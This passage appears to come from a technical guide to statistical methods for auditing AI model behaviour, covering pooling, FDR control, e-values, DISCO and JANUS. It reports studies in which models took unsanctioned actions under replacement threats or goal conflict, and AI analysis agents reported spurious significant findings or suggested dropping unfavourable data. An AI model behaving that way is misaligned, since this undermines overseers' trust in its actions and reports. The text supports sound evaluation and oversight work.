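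A shared theme or template does not guarantee similar behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that the humans in charge would disapprove of. It used 11 simulated work settings, such as an email assistant and a spam filter, and three of these were variations on one scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one variation, but in none of 1,448 runs in another and only 1 of 1,496 in the third. A statistical model that assumed the three rates were similar would have been badly wrong. The mistake would have been obvious with this much data, but might not have been with ten runs of each variation.

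Järviniemi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what makes misbehaviour more likely. They varied 12 features of the settings, such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goals and the company's, and collected 628,653 samples. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they changed what an AI could gain by misbehaving, and these explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six. The effect of goal conflict appeared to grow as models became more capable.

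One analysis of misbehaviour in language models used the HiBayES software but no partial pooling. Each combination of model and setting had its own baseline rate, with a prior fixed in advance. When several models or settings were analysed together, each feature had a single effect across all of them. This complete pooling can misrepresent effects that vary. For example, irrelevant material in the setting increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's, so an average effect would not accurately describe either developer's models.

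The goal-conflict result depended heavily on one setting, in which a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Failing to send the email counted as unsanctioned behaviour, even if the AI had stopped to ask for clarification. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this setting and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

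They describe partial pooling as a more principled alternative, in which each model's sensitivity to a feature would vary from setting to setting around that model's average. But they estimate that it would take many more than 11 settings to give precise answers. A multilevel model estimates how much settings differ by comparing them, so more runs of the same 11 would not have solved the problem. Similarly, an audit can estimate how much the behaviours in a group vary if there are hundreds of them, but with only three, the result will depend mostly on the prior.

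### Priors that leave room for outliers

The normal distribution in the basic model gives extreme outliers almost no probability, so it can outweigh even strong evidence that a behaviour is one. Luettgau and colleagues, in two of their examples, give the standard deviation between subjects a prior with 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the logit scale. The prior did little harm there because thousands of answers outweighed it. It could do more harm in the example audit, where benign and concerning behaviours differ by 3.2 on that scale.

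Suppose σ₂ is 0.2 in a group with a typical propensity of 1%, and one behaviour has five hits in ten. Its most probable propensity under the model is still only 1.2%, because the model assigns an even lower probability to a behaviour that differs greatly from the group than to five hits occurring by chance. In a full analysis, the outlier would also raise the estimate of σ₂, which would reduce the problem but weaken the pooling for the rest of the group.

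A heavy-tailed prior allows for rare large deviations. If we replace the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution that has the same centre and scale and three degrees of freedom, the most probable propensity after five hits is 41%. After two hits, it is still about 1%, so the heavy tail keeps pooling from hiding behaviours with striking results, but pooling can still hide those whose results are only suspicious.

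A mixture prior, such as the two-group model, suits a list of behaviours that are each either nearly absent or fairly common. Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test of AI agents on 165 tasks, with each model attempting each task ten times. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted these results better than one without that extra variation.

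Auditors can test a fitted model with posterior predictive checks, which compare the real audit with new audits simulated from the model. If every behaviour in a group of 100 had a propensity of 1%, only about two groups in a million would contain a behaviour with five or more hits, so finding such a behaviour shows that the model is wrong. But 35% of such groups would contain a behaviour with two or more hits, so the check cannot expose a lone concerning behaviour with two hits.

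Järviniemi and colleagues repeated some of their test configurations 29 more times to estimate how much of the variation any model could predict. A version of their model with extra terms for each setting captured about half of this predictable variation on average, but the version with only the 12 shared features often captured much less.

### When a pool becomes confidently wrong

Pooling averages out errors only if they are independent. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) studied combining prior estimates from language models. They show that if K answers share the same bias, the combined estimate settles on the wrong value while its stated variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so the probability that its interval contains the truth falls towards zero. In their tests, the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than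 a single answer.

The theorem concerns priors, but the same arithmetic applies to behaviours that share a flaw in measurement. Suppose the true rate in a benign group is 1%, and a judge wrongly scores 5% of the harmless runs as hits. The observed rate will be about 6%, and with 1,000 samples its 95% interval will run from roughly 4.5% to 7.4%, well above the true rate. Adding more behaviours with the same flaw would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 6%.

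Efron found a possible case of this in one region of the brain scans, where the results were higher across their whole range, not just at the top. He could not tell whether the cause was a bias in the scanner or a real difference between the children. When he compared the 1,956 locations there with each other instead of with a theoretical standard, none stood out. An auditor who finds that the scores for a whole group of behaviours are elevated by about the same amount should read some of the group's transcripts before reporting each behaviour as a separate problem.

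### Does a multilevel model still need a correction?

Luettgau and colleagues state that their method needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because a single model estimates everything at once. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary, *HiBayES*, also advertises comparisons of many models or benchmarks "without requiring statistical adjustments".

The argument comes from Gelman and colleagues, who see the real problem as a failure to model how the quantities relate to each other. A classical correction leaves the estimates where they are and demands stronger evidence, whereas a multilevel model moves the estimates closer together. Intervals shrink too, but more slowly, so fewer differences remain significant. If V is the variance from sampling noise and A the variance of the true values, pooling multiplies the z-score of a comparison (the difference divided by its standard error)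 by

1 / √(1 + V/A).

When the noise variance is three times the variance of the true differences, pooling halves the z-score, so a difference needs an unpooled z-score of 3.92 to reach the usual threshold of 1.96. When the true differences are large relative to the noise, pooling barely changes the z-score.

Gelman and colleagues compared ordinary analysis with a multilevel model, which partially pools estimates across groups. They used simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, with small true differences between the schools. Across 1,000 simulations, 7% of the comparisons were significant under ordinary analysis, and only 63% of those had the right direction. Under the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations under ordinary analysis and in 5% under the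 multilevel model.

These strong results come from a simulation that drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the multilevel model assumes. When the prior is right, the model's probabilities need no further correction. Among all behaviours with an 80% probability of being concerning, 80% will be concerning, however long the list and however the auditor selects them. The error rate is not guaranteed if the prior is wrong, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) limits the FDR for independent tests without assuming anything about how common or severe the concerning behaviours are.

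Not every Bayesian analysis adjusts for the number of tests. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, studied how to pick out the variables that really affect an outcome from a long list of candidates. They show that the analysis adjusts for the length of the list if it learns the share of real effects from the data. It makes no such adjustment if that share is fixed in advance, regardless of the list's length.

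One simulation mixed 10 real variables with 1, 10, 40 or 90 irrelevant ones. With each variable's prior probability of being real fixed at 50%, the number of false positives rose from 0 to 2, 5 and 10. When the analysis instead estimated the share of real variables from the data, it never produced more than one false positive, but it had less power. With a uniform prior on that share, the probability assigned to one moderately strong real variable fell from 96% to 22% as the number of irrelevant variables grew.

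In the example audit, likewise, if the auditor adds 2,000 benign behaviours to the list and learns the new share, the probability of concern after two hits falls from 79% to 65%. If the share is instead fixed at 50%, the probability stays at 99% after two hits and is 75% after one. An auditor who used that fixed share and flagged every behaviour with a probability above 50% would raise about 182 false flags in the original audit and 373 in the longer one.

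By this reasoning, the fixed priors in *Propensity Inference* don't adjust for the number of effects tested, even though the analysis is Bayesian. One part of the study fits 253 statistical models, one for each pair of language model and setting, and counts the significant effects, so the usual multiple-comparisons concerns apply to it.

Learning the share can also go wrong, because its maximum-likelihood estimate can be exactly 0 or 1, as Scott and Berger prove. In the grouped example, the estimate is 0 in about 65% of the all-benign groups, namely those where no behaviour has two or more hits. If the auditor used that zero as the prior for a retest, ten hits out of ten would still leave the probability of concern at 0%. Putting a prior on the share avoids this.

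An old share, like any prior from an earlier model, can also hide a change. Suppose the developer fixes 45 of the 50 concerning behaviours in each bad group, but the auditor keeps the old 50% share and flags every behaviour there with at least one hit. The auditor would expect about 10% of the flags to be false, but 67% would be. Refitting the multilevel model to the new data would reveal the change, because only about 14 behaviours in each group would have any hits, down from 49.

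Gelman and colleagues accept that FDR control may suit fields such as genetics, where researchers expect a few real effects among a vast number of true zeros. They object mainly to its use in social science, where effects are rarely exactly zero. A behavioural audit in which most misconduct almost never occurs is closer to genetics. An auditor who has promised a particular error rate should therefore use BH to choose which behaviours to flag, and the multilevel model to estimate how often each flagged behaviour occurs. Behaviours that the multilevel model ranks highly but BH does not flag are good candidates for more samples.

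## What if the behaviours to test are chosen during the audit?

The corrections and pooling methods above assume that the auditor fixed the list of behaviours before drawing the first sample. In practice, a human or AI auditor reads some transcripts, notices that the model seems to do something odd, and wants to know whether it is a pattern. Auditors find unanticipated problems this way, but an ordinary p-value is not valid if it is calculated from the same transcripts that suggested the hypothesis.

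### Why the transcripts that suggest a hypothesis cannot also test it

Suppose an auditor has 100 transcripts, six of them hits, and the hits are scattered by chance. The auditor reads the six and looks for something they share. Transcripts have many features unrelated to the misconduct, such as a hurried user, a task involving a spreadsheet, or a long conversation. Say there are 50 such features, independent of each other and each present in half of the transcripts. For any one feature, there is a 2.7% chance that either all six hits have it or all six lack it, which is also the p-value an exact test would give for such a pattern. But the chance that at least one of the 50 features shows this pattern is 74%, so the auditor will usually find one that looks statistically significant.

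Bonferroni's correction would deal with this if the auditor tested all 50 features. In practice the auditor tests only the feature that stood out, so the analysis looks like a single test. A valid correction would have to count every hypothesis the auditor would have formed if the transcripts had been different, and nobody can list those.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report false positives when they choose what to test after seeing the data. They gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A valid test would do so 5% of the time. Some agents corrected for multiple comparisons without being asked, but this didn't help because they had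 also chosen which tests to correct for after seeing the data.

Their remedy uses the fact that an AI agent can be reset and run again. By Bayes' rule, if an analysis has a valid p-value when fixed in advance, then

P(p ≤ t, given that the agent chose this analysis) = t × P(agent chooses it when p ≤ t) / P(agent chooses it at all).

The ratio on the right is the factor by which selection inflates the false-alarm rate. To estimate it, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data and compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks good with how often it picks it overall. If the first rate is twice the second, they double the p-value. In their simulations, this brought false positives back to near 5%. Researchers could check an AI auditor this way, but they would need many reruns and would have to assume that its habits are stable. They couldn't rerun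 a human auditor in the same way, because a human would remember the transcripts they had already read.

Deciding when to stop based on the results so far causes a similar problem. If an experimenter checks a normally distributed measure at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the false-positive rate is about 19%. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) points out that analysts' time used to limit searches for significant results, but that with AI agents each extra look takes almost no effort. Some of the agents it describes suggested dropping the data from unfavourable days.

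Unlike an economist with a fixed dataset, an auditor can generate more transcripts from the model. Testing each new hypothesis on samples drawn after the auditor wrote it down removes the first problem. It doesn't remove the second, and the auditor still needs a way to correct for a list of hypotheses that keeps growing.

### Evidence as a bet

E-values were designed for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the money an auditor has left after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the null were true. Nobody can expect to profit from such bets when the null is true, so a large profit is evidence against it.

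In the example audit, the null hypothesis is a propensity of 1%, and the auditor could bet that it is 20%. Each hit multiplies the auditor's money by 0.20/0.01, or 20, and each sample without a hit multiplies it by 0.80/0.99, or 0.81. If the propensity is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81, which is 1. An auditor who starts with $1 has $73 after two hits in ten samples, and 73 is the likelihood ratio used in Efron's two-group calculation.

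The auditor can stake the winnings from one batch of samples on the next, so e-values from successive batches multiply, and the running product is still an e-value. The auditor may look at the product after every sample and stop whenever they like. If the null is true, the chance that an initial $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20.

The bet must be chosen in advance, and a poor choice can lose money. If the true propensity is 20%, betting on 20% makes the money grow by about 54% per sample in the long run. If the true propensity is 5%, the same bet loses about 5% per sample, even though the null hypothesis is false.

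An auditor who doesn't want to name an alternative can convert a p-value instead. *E-values* (2019) proves that a decreasing function of the p-value is a valid converter, called a calibrator, exactly when the area under it between 0 and 1 is no more than 1. A common family is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), for some κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p, the square-root calibrator. A smaller κ gives larger e-values for very small p-values but smaller e-values for ordinary ones.

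| Hits in 10 | p-value | E-value, betting on 20% | E-value, square-root calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 73 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.00011 | 1,800 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.000002 | 45,000 | 350 |
| 6 | 0.0000000002 | 27 million | 35,000 |

Converting a p-value to an e-value discards a lot of evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a p-value of 0.01, which a close relative of the square-root calibrator turns into an e-value of 9. Converting that e-value back gives a p-value of 1/9. No calibrator can give an e-value above 1/p.

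### The eBH rule and what it costs

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) to e-values. For m hypotheses and a target FDR of q, their eBH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k at which the k-th e-value is at least

m / (q × k),

and flags the first k hypotheses.

The proof is short. If eBH flags k hypotheses, each has an e-value E of at least m/(q × k), so 1/k is at most q × E/m. Each false flag adds 1/k to the false share, so the false share is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most m of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most q. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the quantities are dependent, so this proof, unlike BH's, holds under any dependence.

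On the example audit with a 10% target, the auditor who bet on 20% can flag behaviours with three hits if at least 12 behaviours have that many. The average audit has 32, so eBH flags at three hits and finds 32 of the 100 concerning behaviours, exactly as BH does, and its guarantee holds under any dependence. An auditor who used the square-root calibrator would normally need six hits to flag a behaviour and would find about one of the 100.

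The e-value threshold is strictest, relative to BH, when there is only one discovery. With 200 hypotheses and a 10% target, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 200/0.1, or 2,000. Under the square-root calibrator, that requires a p-value of about 6 in 100 million, compared with 0.0005 under BH. The threshold is easier to meet when there are more discoveries. If 20 of the 200 hypotheses qualify together, each needs an e-value of 100, or a p-value of 0.000025, compared with 0.01 under BH. Repeated batches also help because their e-values can be multiplied. Three batches with p-values of about 0.0016 each are enough to reach 2,000.

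In practice eBH tends to be too strict. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual FDR is often far below the target, which reduces its power. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives a version that can flag more without further assumptions. It considers every set of hypotheses that might be the true nulls. It accepts a list of flags if, for each such set, the average e-value is at least the share of the list that would be false if that set were the true nulls, divided by the FDR target q. With three e-values of 60, 39 and 11 and a 5% target, it flags all three, whereas eBH would flag the last only if it were at least 20. The new version doesn't help when only one e-value is large. If the other 199 of 200 are near zero, that one still has to reach 2,000 at a 10% target.

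E-values also give the auditor some freedom over what to publish. Suppose BH flags 20 behaviours and the auditor reports only the four most alarming. BH's guarantee doesn't cover that choice, because the false flags might all be among those four. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that with e-values, the guarantee holds for any selection of S hypotheses if each has an e-value above m/(q × S). The auditor may therefore pick the four by severity, provided that each has an e-value above m/(4q).

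### DISCO: letting the list grow

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automated auditor around these ideas. They define a behaviour by a null hypothesis that the model lacks some property, for instance that its summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time. Rejecting the null counts as discovering the behaviour. A discovery must therefore be a claim about how often something happens in a stated kind of situation, which excludes the single striking examples that most red-teaming tools look for.

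The proof for eBH treats m, the number of hypotheses, as fixed, but an auditor who invents hypotheses during the audit doesn't know the final number. If the auditor stopped inventing new ones as soon as a harmless behaviour produced a large e-value by chance, m would be small precisely when that e-value was large, and the proof would fail. The safe solution is to fix a maximum in advance and use that as m. But if the maximum is 30 and the auditor tests only 15, every threshold is twice as high as it would have been with a maximum of 15.

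Their algorithm, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses it actually tested. It works in rounds:

1. An AI model, the selector, either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an AI agent commits to one statistical test and one null rate, which stay the same in every later round.
3. A separate model, which has seen none of the earlier results, writes a fresh batch of prompts, and the target answers them.
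4. The test gives a p-value, the calibrator turns it into an e-value, and DISCO multiplies this into the running product for that hypothesis.
5. DISCO freezes a hypothesis once its product reaches a ceiling or it has had its maximum number of rounds. A frozen hypothesis gets no more samples.

When the budget runs out, eBH evaluates all the hypotheses together. The experiments used a ceiling of 50 and a maximum of three rounds. DISCO also abandoned any hypothesis whose product fell below 0.99.

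DISCO justifies the smaller m by restricting what the selector sees. Between rounds, the selector receives only the coarse bin each product is in, such as "below 0.99" or "between 0.99 and 50", and never the exact values or the target's answers. Given a harmless hypothesis's history of bins, its exact e-value is then independent of everything else in the audit, including how many hypotheses the selector went on to propose. The guarantee also requires that the p-values have a known distribution under the null, which random tie-breaking can ensure, and that the target's answers not depend on earlier queries.

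The resulting bound, set before the run, is

FDR ≤ q × A + M × H,

where M is the maximum possible number of hypotheses, H is the chance that a harmless one reaches the ceiling, and A is the largest average e-value, over the permitted numbers of rounds, of a harmless one that hasn't. With the square-root calibrator, a ceiling of 200, three rounds and at most 30 hypotheses, A is 1.00 and H is 0.00006, so a 5% target gives a bound of 5.2%. With more aggressive bets (κ = 0.2) and a ceiling of 50, the bound rises to 12%.

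For their main experiments, Madras and colleagues used a bound calculated after each run. It limits the FDR to 10% as long as no harmless hypothesis reached the ceiling. That condition could fail in at most about 4% of runs on text and 2% on images. If those runs are counted as complete failures, the proven limit is 14% for text and 12% for images.

The experiments also included a selector that could read everything, because one that can't read any answers seems poorly placed to think of behaviours to test. The unrestricted selector's bound uses the actual e-values of the hypotheses below the ceiling. If one of ten such hypotheses finishes at 45, their average is at least 4.5, and in the basic form of the calculation a 10% target becomes a bound of at least 45%. The restricted selector made more true discoveries on the text tasks, 8.9 per run against 5.3, and the two were nearly equal on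 images.

### How often unaided auditor models are wrong

The experiments covered two text tasks and three image tasks:

- **Word count:** for which dishes is a French recipe longer than the English one?
- **Hedging:** on which contested topics does the model answer without any words of doubt?
- **Cats:** when does an image model favour a particular coat colour?
- **Handedness:** when does it mostly draw right-handed people?
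- **Symmetry:** which half-drawn patterns can it mirror correctly?

No list of true behaviours exists for these models, so Madras and colleagues checked each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. A new agent, told to try both to prove and to disprove the claim, ran the queries and a statistical test. A pattern counted as a true discovery if its p-value was 5% or less. They estimated the false discovery rate mainly with Storey's method, which uses the large p-values from these checks. One hundred queries can miss weak effects. For example, a behaviour that occurs 15% of the time, when the null rate is 10%, would fail the check more than half the time.

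They compared DISCO with five ways of using a language model as an auditor without statistics. "Self-report" asks the target to describe its own habits. Uniform probing spreads queries over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing asks fewer questions but repeats each one several times. Adaptive red teaming chooses new prompts based on earlier answers. The "investigator agent" does this too, and keeps a running research log.

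| Method | Estimated FDR, text | Estimated FDR, images | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 67% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 59% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 51% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
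| eBH with a fixed maximum | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Every unaided method had an FDR of about 40% or more when averaged over all tasks, but the rate varied widely. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The request for a ranked list may have inflated the rates. On the text tasks, most of these methods returned an average of 7.5 patterns every time, which suggests that they were filling a quota regardless of how many they had found.

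Self-report did worst on text. In one case, an image model's self-report listed trouble mirroring dense or fragmented patterns, but the model then mirrored 99 out of 100 correctly. The verified discoveries are modest but specific. For example, prompts about gentle cats produce more orange cats than prompts about aggressive cats.

Adding eBH to the five unaided methods brought their FDR down to around the 10% target but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Part of that loss comes from the strict threshold, and part from setting aside half of the queries for testing, which leaves fewer for the search. On some image tasks the FDR stayed well above 10%, reaching 29% for self-report on handedness. By the proof, this can't happen if the tests are valid. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too loosely worded to mean the same thing in the two rounds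 of testing.

DISCO made about 60% to 70% more true discoveries than the comparable search that ran eBH with a fixed maximum. The gain varied by task, and on symmetry both found about one pattern per run. A simpler method, which reported any hypothesis as soon as its e-value reached 10 and did not control the FDR, made 7.9 true discoveries on text and 5.9 on images, with a measured FDR of 1%. However, its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were sparse, as they usually are in a safety audit. An auditor looking for sabotage therefore shouldn't be reassured by its good results on the recipe and cat tasks. None of the five tasks involves serious misconduct, and the largest budget was 900 queries.

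### Shuffled decoys for transcripts that already exist

DISCO needs access to the target throughout the audit. An auditor who has only a finished set of transcripts can avoid the problem of invented hypotheses by fixing a very large list of hypotheses before looking at any results. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) does this for economists who study text. It tests all of the tens of thousands of concepts produced by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into interpretable concepts. The procedure limits the probability of k or more false findings, for a small k that the researcher chooses, and it allows for any dependence between concepts. Researchers have little room to pick a convenient hypothesis, but they can't find anything that isn't on the list.

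JANUS, the method *Measurement Under Selection* uses to find error patterns, considers far fewer candidates. The auditor lists yes-or-no features of the test questions, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors to be analysed, and splits the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half. For each feature, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between questions with and without it.

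To learn how large a difference chance alone can produce, JANUS creates decoys. It takes a feature and shuffles its yes and no labels among the questions, which keeps the group sizes and destroys any real connection with the errors. Suppose there are L real features and N decoys, and at some threshold R real features and D decoys show a difference at least that large. JANUS estimates the share of the R that are false as

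(L/N) × D / R.

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It then checks the surviving features on the holdout half and reports a feature if the difference there has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The holdout check matters even when a feature passes the decoy screen. In one analysis of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, one feature passed the screen with a 36-point difference in error rate, but the difference was only 5 points on the holdout questions.

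In a test with 160 questions about invented company records, Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which overlapped with the first. It confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks. Applying BH to exact tests of the same features gave the same results on all three sets of questions.

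The researchers also ran both methods on the shuffled-error test described earlier, in which every reported pattern is false. Both methods had a 10% target and used the same holdout check. The table gives the share of 50,000 shuffles in which each method reported at least one pattern.

| Questions | BH, before holdout | JANUS, before holdout | BH, confirmed | JANUS, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
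| Company records | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The excess on LongBench v2 comes mostly from having too few decoys, with only 100 for 41 features. If a single feature beats all 100 decoys, D is zero, so the estimated false share is zero and the feature passes. When there are no real effects, each feature and decoy is equally likely to rank first, so a feature would rank first in 41/141, or 29%, of audits if they were all unrelated. The features used here overlap, which lowers the figure to about 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the stricter setting mentioned earlier, it was 9.8%. Adding one to the decoy count, as permutation tests do, would prevent estimates of zero, but with 41 features a lone finding would then need at least 409 decoys to pass.

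JANUS also has very little power at these sample sizes. In simulations with one real feature that raised the error rate by 10 points, it confirmed the feature in 3.3%, 3.7% and 1.5% of runs for the three designs. For JANUS to confirm the feature in 80% of runs, the difference had to be about 36 points in the first two designs and 46 in the third. In the LongBench v2 design, JANUS is therefore more likely to confirm a false pattern when there is nothing to find (8.5%) than to confirm a real 10-point difference when there is one. The lack of findings on the two benchmarks is almost no evidence about whether moderate patterns exist. Adding questions would only partly help, because the holdout rule would still reject most patterns with a true difference below 10 points.

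### What each method guarantees

DISCO is proven to keep the FDR below a stated limit, even when hypotheses are invented mid-audit and the behaviours are related. The proof requires fresh samples, valid tests and a selector that uses only the information the rules allow. JANUS has no such proof. Its 10% figure is an estimate, and *Measurement Under Selection* states that it doesn't bound the FDR. When the list of behaviours is fixed and the transcripts already exist, exact tests followed by BH are the better choice because they found the same patterns with fewer false alarms.

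Neither method lets an auditor revise a hypothesis and keep the evidence already collected for it. If an auditor starts with "the model flatters its users" and narrows this to "the model flatters users who mention a deadline" after reading the transcripts, the narrower claim is a new hypothesis, and its e-value starts at 1. Madras and colleagues leave how to reuse data and modify hypotheses as open questions.

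## How should samples be divided between searching and confirming?

Auditors tend to overestimate how often a behaviour occurs if they rely on the samples that first revealed it. Retesting with fresh samples corrects this bias but leaves fewer samples for finding other problems. In the example audit, a good split is to use a little over half of the samples for searching and the rest for retesting every behaviour that produced a hit.

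### Why flagged behaviours look worse than they are

Chance has usually inflated the counts of behaviours that reach a flagging threshold. In the example, the model shows each concerning behaviour 20% of the time, but those that reach the three-hit threshold of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) average 3.5 hits in ten, so the auditor would report a rate of 35%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For normally distributed estimates, van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. Hit counts follow the same pattern:

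| True propensity | Chance of 3 or more hits in 10 | Average observed rate when flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 10% | 7% | 32% |
| 20% | 32% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 52% |

The observed rate of a flagged behaviour averages 31% to 35% whether its propensity is 5% or 20%, so this rate hardly distinguishes an occasional problem from a common one.

The exaggeration also grows as the threshold rises, so the corrections that best protect an audit from false flags inflate the observed rates most. With Bonferroni's four-hit threshold, a flagged concerning behaviour has an average observed rate of 43%.

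Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Van Zwet and Cator proved that, among significant results, the usual interval contains the true value less often than it should if power is below 50%. In the example, the 95% Wilson interval contains a true propensity of 20% in 97% of all audits, but in only 90% of those where the behaviour gets three or more hits. If the true propensity is 5%, the interval never contains it in those audits, because even after only three hits the interval starts at 11%.

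An inflated rate can also make the follow-up sample too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how this happens in medicine. A small trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of some event by 35%, so researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The true reduction is only 8%, so the second trial finds no effect and people conclude that the result failed to replicate. Similarly, an auditor who believed an inflated hit rate of 35% would calculate that ten fresh samples have a 91% chance of producing at least two hits. At the true rate of 20%, the chance is 62%, so more than a third of the real problems would not be confirmed.

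Shrinkage removes the exaggeration if the prior is right. Fresh samples remove it without a prior if the auditor calculates the rate from them alone. If the auditor instead combined 50 fresh samples with the original ten, benign behaviours with at least one hit in the search would have an average estimated rate of 2.6%, although their true rate is 1%.

### A two-stage audit

In a two-stage version of the example audit, the auditor does the following:

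1. Draw ten samples of each of the 2,000 behaviours, or 20,000 in all.
2. Keep every behaviour with at least one hit. On average, this leaves 182 benign and 89 concerning behaviours.
3. Draw 50 fresh samples of each of these 271 behaviours, or about 13,550 in all.
4. Flag the behaviours with at least four hits among the fresh samples.

A benign behaviour gets four or more hits in 50 samples 0.16% of the time, and a concerning one does 99.4% of the time. The audit therefore uses about 33,550 samples and produces, on average, 89 true flags and 0.3 false ones.

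| Design | Total samples | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each, flag at 2 hits | 20,000 | 62 | 8 |
| 17 each, flag at 3 hits | 34,000 | 69 | 1.2 |
| 17 each, flag at 2 hits | 34,000 | 88 | 23 |
| 10 each, then 30 fresh, flag at 3 hits | 28,100 | 85 | 0.6 |
| 10 each, then 50 fresh, flag at 4 hits | 33,550 | 89 | 0.3 |
| 31 each, flag at 4 hits | 62,000 | 89 | 0.5 |

Spreading the same budget evenly gives 17 samples per behaviour. The auditor must then either miss 31 of the concerning behaviours or accept 23 false flags. Matching the two-stage result with even sampling takes nearly twice the budget, because 95% of the extra samples go to benign behaviours, compared with only two-thirds of the samples in the retest.

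The retest also needs a much milder correction for multiple comparisons. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (Guo and Romano, 2017) describes a procedure that first selects hypotheses and then applies Bonferroni to the selected ones. It controls the error rate because, for a true null hypothesis, the statistic used for selection is independent of the one used for testing. Fresh samples meet this condition, so the auditor can correct for 271 tests instead of 2,000. With 50 samples per behaviour, Bonferroni at 5% requires five hits and finds 88 of the concerning behaviours, compared with 12 in the original audit.

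Retesting cannot recover the 11 or so concerning behaviours that had no hits in the search, because the search results do not distinguish them from about 1,700 benign behaviours that also had none. The two-stage design is worse at detecting rarer problems. It detects a behaviour with a propensity of 10% about half the time and one with a propensity of 5% about a tenth of the time.

### How much to spend on the search

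The retest can remove false alarms but can't recover behaviours the search missed, so the search needs enough samples to get at least one hit on most concerning behaviours. If the auditor drew only five samples of each behaviour and spent the rest of the 33,550 on retests, every retested behaviour would get about 147 fresh samples, far more than it needs. The audit would find only 67 concerning behaviours, because the other 33 would never reach the retest. Drawing 12 samples per behaviour in the search and 31 in the retest gives 90 true flags and 0.8 false ones. The best split therefore uses around ten to twelve search samples per behaviour, and the results vary little within that range.

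Drug researchers face the same choice when they screen large libraries of chemicals. In *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control*, Feng, Basu and colleagues (2017) present a program that simulates different splits of a fixed budget and picks the split that yields the most confirmed finds. The program controls the false discovery rate (FDR) only in the second stage, since the first stage is meant to shorten the list.

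They applied it to a library of 51,840 compounds from a search for Alzheimer's treatments. The real costs were unavailable, so they assumed a budget of $500,000 and a price of $1 per first-stage measurement. When a second-stage measurement cost $2, the best design measured every compound 7 times and then measured 4,936 of them another 13 times. When it cost $50, the best design still measured every compound 6 times, but then measured only 1,136 of them another 3 times. The search took 73% of the budget in the $2 case and 62% in the $50 case, compared with 60% in the example audit. An auditor whose retests need expensive human judges should likewise shorten the list of retests before cutting the search.

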